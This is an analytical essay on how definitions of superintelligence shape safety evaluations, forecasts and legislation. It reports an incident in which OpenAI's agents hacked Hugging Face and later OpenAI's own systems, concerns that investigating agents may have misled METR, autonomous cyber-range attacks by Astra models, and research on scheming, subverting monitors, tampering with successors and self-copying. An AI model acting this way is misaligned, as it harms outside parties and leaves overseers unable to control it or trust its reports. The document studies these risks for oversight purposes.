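There were enough transcripts. If 30,000 agents were running and 1,200 used the message board, a random sample of 75 transcripts would have included at least one from those 1,200 about 95% of the time. But most of the transcripts METR received were extremely long, many of them millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a reviewer would have had to recognise what the messages meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports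 that OpenAI now examines its agents' written reasoning and actions much more closely. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, although reviewing is easier when people already know what went wrong.

Even afterwards, the record was hard to analyse. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and METR says it can't exclude the possibility that they misled it on purpose. The investigation also didn't cover the events in May or the attacking agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

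ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions similar admissions of incidents from Anthropic and Meta. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Estimating failure rates would also require the logs to count the runs in which nothing went wrong, because a list of ten incidents doesn't show whether they happened in a thousand runs or a billion.

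## How the definition changes a safety evaluation

Suppose a company asks an outside evaluator to examine a new model before release. If the evaluator defines superintelligence by capability, it looks for the model's best performance. It gives the model good tools and plenty of computing power, uses a version that rarely refuses, and counts a success even after several failures. If the definition also covers behaviour, the evaluator has to test the version customers will get, with its refusals intact, and has to repeat tasks, vary the conditions and search the logs for misconduct.

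One set of tests can't easily measure both capability and behaviour. Evaluators can test a version of a model trained not to refuse to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but they learn little from that test about whether the released version would do so.

### Thresholds in named domains

AI developers mostly avoid the word "superintelligence" in their safety frameworks, which commit them to certain precautions once their models develop certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains and sets two thresholds in each.

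| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training real help in making a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
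| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that reaches the High threshold in any domain needs strong security controls. If it reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, it needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At the Critical threshold, precautions must be in place during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate ones.

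OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to a definition of superintelligence, and it can be met by evidence of either capability or behaviour. The evidence of capability is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, and the evidence of behaviour is several months of faster progress, which it calls a lagging indicator. Since either is enough, precautions can begin before those months of progress have happened.

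Named domains are much easier to test than "virtually all domains". They also cover narrow systems, such as a program that could only design pathogens, which might reach Critical in biology without being superintelligent under any definition. But a very general system could do harm in a domain missing from the list. OpenAI left out persuasion, for example, because it judged that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people to be killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

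Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tied safety measures to capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, linked thresholds for weapons and AI research to increasingly strict sets of protections. That May, Anthropic applied the stricter set to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Reaching a level led to a review of the safety argument before release. For advanced AI research abilities, it also led to a review before large-scale internal use.

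In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

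A Critical rating therefore didn't keep the model off the market. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to Critical capabilities, and the commitment to halt applied only until it specified one. OpenAI also acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber functions as a precaution would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

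### The Zero Energy cyber range

On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published outside evidence on the Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into on its own. Unlike the institute's previous benchmark range, this one had no deliberate weak route for models to find.

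Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on each computer. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. The institute gave it only an objective, which was to take control of the research section by obtaining the stored password data of the main administrator account.

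| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

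Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions, and the institute had switched off a Windows feature that protects login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they effectively started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

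The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. That was the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version. The lack of internet access may have limited the models' performance, and Zorz reports that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

According to Thesis9, the institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, in particular the criterion about carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target from a high-level goal. The evidence for this is good, although the router mistake leaves some doubt about how well defended the target was. The range didn't test the other criterion, which concerns unknown flaws in many real critical systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to testing it, because it includes challenges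 on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the Elite category. Meeting one criterion is enough for the rating, so these failures don't count against it.

If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs also rule out a failure rate above about 22% with 95% confidence, but only for the one network tested. Twelve runs on each of twenty different networks would be much better evidence about well-defended networks in general.

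An evaluator who insists on reliability can recognise a danger too late. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's earlier and easier range in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported. That success rate would be poor for an employee, but if each attempt has the same chance, an attacker who makes five has an 83% chance of getting in at least once.

### Testing what a model tends to do

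The institute told the models to attack, so its test can't show whether they would do so unasked. Evaluators can fairly urge a model to do its best in a capability test, but a propensity test, which measures whether a model tends to misbehave, has to leave that choice to the model.

Apollo Research tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align and control them or their successors. To continue safely, Apollo argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

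- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. Checking whether training rewarded subversion requires examining the training tasks and how they were scored. Testing whether monitors would detect subversive reasoning requires experiments with planted examples of it. Evaluations can support the claim about the model's tendencies, though less well if the model recognises them as tests.

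The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish because it contains the word "never". Suppose a model carries out a million tasks inside a company and attempts subversion in ten. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the records will miss all ten attempts about 90% of the time. The review could still show that attempts are rare, but one might be enough for a sufficiently capable model to sabotage its successor.

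### Unable, contained or trusted

In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four forms for advanced AI. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system can be trusted to behave well although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The fourth form only moves the problem of trust to the advisers.

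To make an inability argument, an evaluator has to show that the model couldn't do the dangerous task even with good elicitation. Test scores are lower bounds on capability, so the evaluator also needs to leave a safety margin. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9 notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

A containment argument needs tests of the whole setup, including permissions, monitors and the staff who respond to alarms. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers train a deliberately hostile agent, or play one themselves, and check that the monitors catch it. But a model far more capable than the testers and any agent they can train may find a way out that none of them tried.

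A trust argument needs evidence about behaviour. OpenAI's framework lists attempts to provoke misconduct, large-scale use in realistic settings and the history of earlier deployments. A system waiting for an opportunity to misbehave could also behave well, so a developer would also want evidence from training and from inside the network.

The definition of superintelligence affects which safety arguments a developer can still use. If a system far outperforms humans in virtually all domains, hardly anyone could argue that it was unable to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A capability definition therefore identifies roughly the point at which arguments from inability stop being credible. Testing a system against a behaviour definition provides some of the evidence needed to argue that it can be trusted, but not all of it, since a system can pursue a harmful aim consistently.

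Safety arguments increasingly have to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for each stage, from sandboxes during research to alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use.

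### Four systems under each definition

Imagine four systems. The first has consistently outperformed the best experts in nearly every field for three years, with complete logs. The second has the same peak ability but fails unpredictably on a third of its tasks. The third is an ordinary customer-service agent that has handled ten million requests with hardly any mistakes. The fourth finished training yesterday and matches the first system's test results, but nobody has used it for real work.

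| System | Capability definition | Behaviour definition | Scrutiny it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and stable | Superintelligent | Superintelligent | Full tests of dangerous abilities, and a check of what it consistently aims at |
| Capable and erratic | Superintelligent if peak performance counts | Not superintelligent | The same tests of ability, and limits on work where mistakes are costly |
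| Weak and stable | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent | Ordinary product checks |
| Capable but untested in use | Superintelligent | Undecided | Full tests of ability, and containment while evidence about its behaviour accumulates |

Capability definitions differ on whether an erratic system counts as superintelligent, because only some of them require reliability. For a safety evaluation, a definition that doesn't require reliability is better, because an attacker can try again after a failure.

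The untested system matters most in practice because every new model starts out untested. If a company took precautions only for systems that met a behaviour definition, it would take none when it knew least about the model. A capability definition avoids this problem, but it puts the untested system in the same class as one with three years of records, even though a hospital would have good reason to treat them differently.

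### Scrutiny for ability, permission for conduct

One compromise is to use capability to decide which systems need scrutiny and behaviour to decide which can be deployed. All three of the capable systems would then get a full evaluation, but only the stable one would have a record to support its use in a hospital. OpenAI's framework already works roughly like this. Capability thresholds determine when safeguards are necessary, and evidence of good behaviour is one way to argue that the safeguards are sufficient.

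The compromise puts each kind of mistake where it does less damage. A false alarm about capability costs an evaluation, and a delay in granting permission costs some useful work. But the amount of permission should depend on how much a failure could cost. Suppose a company accepts an average loss of $B$ dollars per task, one failure would cost $L$ dollars, and the system has completed $n$ independent tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as $3/n$, so the company should require:

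$$\frac{3}{n}\,L \le B \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \le \frac{Bn}{3}$$

If the company accepts an average loss of $10 per task, 3,000 tasks without a failure would justify giving the system work where a failure costs up to $10,000. Work where a failure could cost $100 billion would require 30 billion such tasks. The company can therefore use the system's record to approve ordinary work, but for catastrophic risks it has to rely mainly on containment or other evidence.

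The main objection is that a model can be dangerous inside a company before it has any record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might also set up an unauthorised copy of itself within the company or tamper with its successor. A rule that applied only to release would come too late to prevent any of this.

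The objection holds for release, but the compromise still works because permission can come in stages, starting with further training and running the model in a sandbox. The model has no record at that point, so the developer needs an argument that the sandbox will contain it, and has to test the containment before relying on it. OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents in July. As the model builds up a record, the company can give it more access, although a good record in a sandbox is weaker evidence of what the model would do outside one.

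Competition could also weaken the rule. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with those conditions, whether a system is permitted could depend partly on another company's conduct.

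### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before release. They could measure its abilities, but they saw little of its behaviour during training or internal use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving assessors employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They could then check things that testing the model alone would not reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every agent.

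For METR's review of its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic provided existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, which makes them less dependent on what the company chooses to share. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

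OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate subversion in training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

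Each assessor's access is limited to an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it wasn't allowed to examine.

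Four months is much longer than a typical test before release, but GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Even if all six of Apollo's staff only read transcripts, at ten minutes each, for four months, they would read about 23,000. The July evaluation alone involved tens of thousands of agents, so embedded assessors have to sample the transcripts and rely on AI systems for much of the reading.

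Assessors can't stop a release themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. An assessor who finds a serious problem has to persuade one of those groups to act, or publish the finding and hope that outside pressure makes the company act.

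## Forecasts and the definitions behind them

Unlike an evaluator, a forecaster has to apply a definition of superintelligence to a system nobody has built yet. The forecaster usually gives the answer as a year, which people then repeat without the definition, although changing the definition can move the year by decades.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They randomly assigned each respondent one of two wordings. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, which 774 people answered, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both concerned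 what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The combined forecasts gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too, and the second date should be no later than the first. The answers therefore fail a consistency check like the ones Fluri and colleagues used on language models. Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views to begin with.

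The 69-year gap doesn't show that researchers expect to wait that long between the two events. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because the questions differed in other ways. Before forecasting full automation, people given the occupation wording had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about replacing surgeons may have made full automation seem further away. Only the task wording told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

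The date at which a group gives an event even odds also exaggerates small differences of opinion when people are very unsure. Suppose the group's probability rises by half a percentage point a year around the middle of its forecast. A question wording that lowers the probability by ten points then delays the date by 20 years. The forecast date for full automation was 2164 in the previous year's survey, so it moved by 48 years between the two surveys.

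The gap also appeared in an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which had 352 respondents. Its even-odds date for full automation was 122 years away, much later than the date for machines that could do every task.

Some changes of definition should change the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid for. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Respondents thought machines could already do 21.5%, so they expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. This is coherent, since the last tasks may well be the hardest. But it means that two people who agree about AI could give dates 25 years apart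 for "nearly all tasks" if one means 90% and the other means 99%.

These surveys are now dated, and newer results are mixed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress than technology companies promise. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worse than the experts, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. These results are a good reason to move expert dates earlier, but they don't show how much earlier for superintelligence, because forecasting it is very different from forecasting the next 18 months.

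### The milestones behind the dates of late 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published for the AI Futures Project, forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They describe the second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), both as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

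Human researchers could still be useful when the SAR milestone is met, and a company might not lay off any of them. Suppose the best humans alone would produce one unit of research a month, the AIs alone 1.5 units, and both together five. The milestone is met because the company would keep the AIs if it had to choose. But firing the humans would cut output by 70%, so a sensible company would keep both.

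The forecasting group Sentinel asked its members when an AI system would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or AI companies. Five forecasters gave medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, making 2031 the middle estimate. By November, Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

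A reader suggested that Sentinel borrow the AI Futures Project's more concrete definition of superintelligence. It requires that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the system's lead over the best humans be more than twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Sentinel replied that it made little sense for a periodical to "sweat the operationalization much". The reader answered that their own median forecast could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on the definition.

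The borrowed definition is more exact, but it needs a scale on which gaps can be compared, and Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. The definition can also be impossible to meet on an ordinary percentage score. If the median professional scores 50% and the best human 80%, a superintelligence would have to score more than 140%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for "full automation". Patel (2026) reports this date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, when introducing a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, but doesn't define the term there. It might mean that machines could do all work, as in the 2023 survey, or that they are actually doing it. The second could come decades after the first if laws or customers kept people in their jobs.

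Other forecasters define the milestone by the consequences a system could cause. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* sets the milestone at an AI that could advance technology by a subjective century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. Both are capability definitions because they concern what a system could do if it tried or had the resources.

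The assumption of no slowdown also matters. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so including the chance of a slowdown changes the forecast from "probably" to "probably not". Forecasters also have to define a slowdown, because two of them could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's pause of a training run in August was enough to void a bet.

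### Disagreeing about words or about the world

Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They are much closer on this shared question than headlines might suggest. Because Patel describes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, headlines could easily present the two as 13 years apart.

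A 20% chance over about two years is roughly 10% a year. If that rate continued, the median would fall around 2033. Erdil's median of 2040 therefore implies either that the yearly chance falls to about 4% after 2028 or that full automation is a harder milestone than outperforming human experts. Both are probably true. Full automation is harder in that it would ordinarily include physical work, and the yearly chance could fall because Erdil's doubts about a rapid explosion concern a particular mechanism that may work soon or not at all.

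That mechanism is the software-only singularity. AI systems find ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips more efficiently, and the savings are used to build better AI systems, which find further savings. If the loop continues for long enough, it could compress ten years of progress into months. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop could slow down and stop. Erdil gives the loop a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Which estimate is right depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much of it needs more chips, so no choice of words would settle the disagreement.

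Forecasters can find out how much of a disagreement is verbal by answering each other's questions. Suppose Ana expects AI to be able to do all office work by 2028, and Ben expects it to be able to do all jobs by 2040. If Ben's date for office work is 2033, they disagree about the world by five years, and the other seven of the 12 years come from the definition. But if Ana's date for all jobs is 2031, they disagree by nine years on that question, and only three come from the definition. There is no single correct split, so it is better to report all four dates.

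Sentinel's five forecasters all answered the same question, but their medians spanned 20 years. Some may have read "much better" more strictly than others, but a spread that wide probably comes mostly from different expectations about AI.

Forecasters can also agree about future test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects powerful AI soon, and Erdil. Someone who expects powerful AI later may expect scores to rise just as fast but doubt that the tests measure progress towards general ability. In that case, predicting the scores well doesn't show whose date for powerful AI is better. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected powerful AI early predicted about as well as the rest.

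A change in one person's forecast is most informative when the milestone stays the same. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. The wording didn't change, so this was a real change of mind. According to Lifland and colleagues, the biggest cause was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, a small disagreement with the AI Futures Project about the same event.

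Older dates are harder to compare. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that Kokotajlo gave a median of 2027 both in November 2023, for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and in January 2025, for AGI. The forecast may not have changed, if Kokotajlo meant the same thing by both descriptions, but readers can't tell that from the year alone.

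### One imagined world

Suppose that at the end of 2029 a laboratory has a system with the following properties, and nobody has slowed development:

- It does AI research better than the world's best researchers could without AI.
- It narrowly outperforms top experts at 97% of cognitive tasks. Humans are still better at the other 3%, which include negotiating treaties and writing comedy.
- Robots still can't operate on patients or mend roofs as well and cheaply as people.
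- The laboratory has never let anyone outside use it.

Sentinel's question and the AI Futures Project's milestones are live forecasts. The table adds the two survey wordings, Erdil's milestone and an invented question about actual use.

| Question | Kind | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR: would a company choose AI researchers alone over the best humans without AI? | Capability, but only dependable AI would be chosen | Yes | The system does better research |
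| TED-AI, as better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Capability | Probably yes | 97% of cognitive tasks is close to all |
| TED-AI, as able to automate all white-collar work | Capability, with dependability implied | No | Diplomats and comedy writers are still better |
| AI Futures Project's superintelligence | Capability | No | The lead over humans is too narrow |
| Sentinel's superintelligence | Capability | No | It fails both "much better" and "every" |
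| Every task, better and more cheaply | Capability and cost | No | People still mend roofs better |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Capability and cost | No | People are still better surgeons |
| Erdil's "full automation" | Unclear | Almost certainly no | Much physical work still needs people |
| Has the system done most of a large company's office work for a year? | Behaviour | No | No company has used it |

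The answer for the same system in the same world therefore ranges from a clear yes to a clear no, depending on the definition. Even the two descriptions of TED-AI give different answers. If the system learned diplomacy and comedy, it would meet both descriptions, but Sentinel's question would still resolve no because the lead would be narrow.

If the laboratory then releases the system unchanged, none of the capability answers changes that day. The answer to the question about office work could become yes a year later at the earliest, and only if a company handed over the work and the system did it properly. Almost all the prominent dates of late 2026 are for capability, so a hospital can't use them to predict when it will have a system with a record worth trusting.

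### Which questions anyone can settle

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online tracker, shows why forecasters like tests. It counts a predicted gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a hit because Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, a score that is hard to dispute. It counts "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" as a miss, but many programmers were using coding agents that year, so someone could dispute this verdict unless the forecast had specified how many agents would join and what they would do. However, employers could learn little from the medal about whether an agent could do a job.

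Forecasts about test scores also need precise terms. Two people who bet in March on when a model would score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 could now disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on an adapted setup counts.

The larger problem is choosing a score that corresponds to the event people care about. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to forecast its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. This measure is closer to what they want to know, but outsiders can't easily check it.

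Judging events after they happen can be difficult too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades an older survey's 32 milestones, calls it "hard and subjective" to work out exactly when AI first achieved something. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revising this to about 75%, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The qualitative predictions may really have been more accurate, but forecasters also have more room to be generous when they grade their own descriptions than when they grade numbers.

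A question about operation might also resolve too late to be useful. If an overthrown government were the only accepted evidence for Christiano's milestone, the question would resolve only after the overthrow, when nobody could collect on a bet. A question meant as a warning therefore has to resolve on capability.

For less drastic milestones, forecasters can ask about both capability and behaviour and estimate the delay between them. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a system will pass a named set of tests by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that, if it does, a large company will hand over most of its office work within two years. The chance of both is 40%. If a system passes the tests by the deadline, the first prediction is settled, leaving a 50% chance that a large company hands over the work.

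## Definitions in bills, contracts and official usage

A vague definition of superintelligence does more harm in a law than in a forecast. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act became law, a developer who misread its definition could go to prison for up to 20 years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

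### The main definition in the ban

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill counts a system as a superintelligence if it either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both are capability definitions, so a newly trained system that has never been deployed could meet either one.

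The first is much looser than Bostrom's definition. Bostrom requires a superintelligence to "greatly" exceed humans in "virtually all" domains, but the bill sets no margin, and "most" can mean just over half. If there were 100 domains, a system that was slightly better than people in 51 of them and useless in the rest would be a superintelligence under the bill.

Press reports have made the bill's definition sound even looser. Cappelletti describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" but omits how many domains the definition requires, so a reader might think the bill bans chess programs.

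Three weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold for superintelligence. The summary, dated September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Matching humans is the usual standard for AGI, so this wording would have banned AGI too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the model also met the summary's definition of superintelligence.

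Whether today's models exceed human performance in most domains depends on which humans a court compares them with. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would probably beat a randomly chosen adult in most academic subjects and programming languages, but professionals still beat Fable 5.2 on most of the Remote Labor Index. The phrase "human cognitive performance" fits either comparison, so a prosecutor would compare the models with the random adult and a defence lawyer would compare them with the professionals.

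The second definition could cover a narrow system that the first would miss, such as one that is superhuman only at biology but could carry out an attack. Its drawback is that nobody can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity. Evaluators can test parts of that ability, as the AI Security Institute did with its simulated company network, but a court would have to decide how many such results are enough to prove the whole. The September summary made the definition easier to satisfy by including "undermining the U.S. government", which a good propaganda program might arguably do.

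### Systems that someone could easily modify

The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited capabilities. Without a phrase like this, a developer could avoid the ban by leaving out memory or tools that customers could quickly add. The phrase would also cover a model that had dangerous abilities but refused to use them, if a little retraining could remove the refusals.

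The difficulty is deciding what "easily" means. A regulator could set a cost limit, such as 1% of the original training cost. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would be $10 million, which a large company could easily spend and a hobbyist couldn't.

What is easy also changes after a model's release. A better scaffold published later might make an unchanged model illegal. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much an adapted setup can help. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. A workable rule would therefore need a date for judging what was easy, and a grace period for owners when the answer changed.

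### The precursor traits

The ban also reaches systems that aren't superintelligent. Del Schlangen writes in the magazine Reason that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, defined as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. The six include automating AI research and hacking, according to Schlangen, and helping with weapons, deceiving humans and self-modification, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

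| Trait | Capability or conduct | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | Capability | OpenAI's agents complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours |
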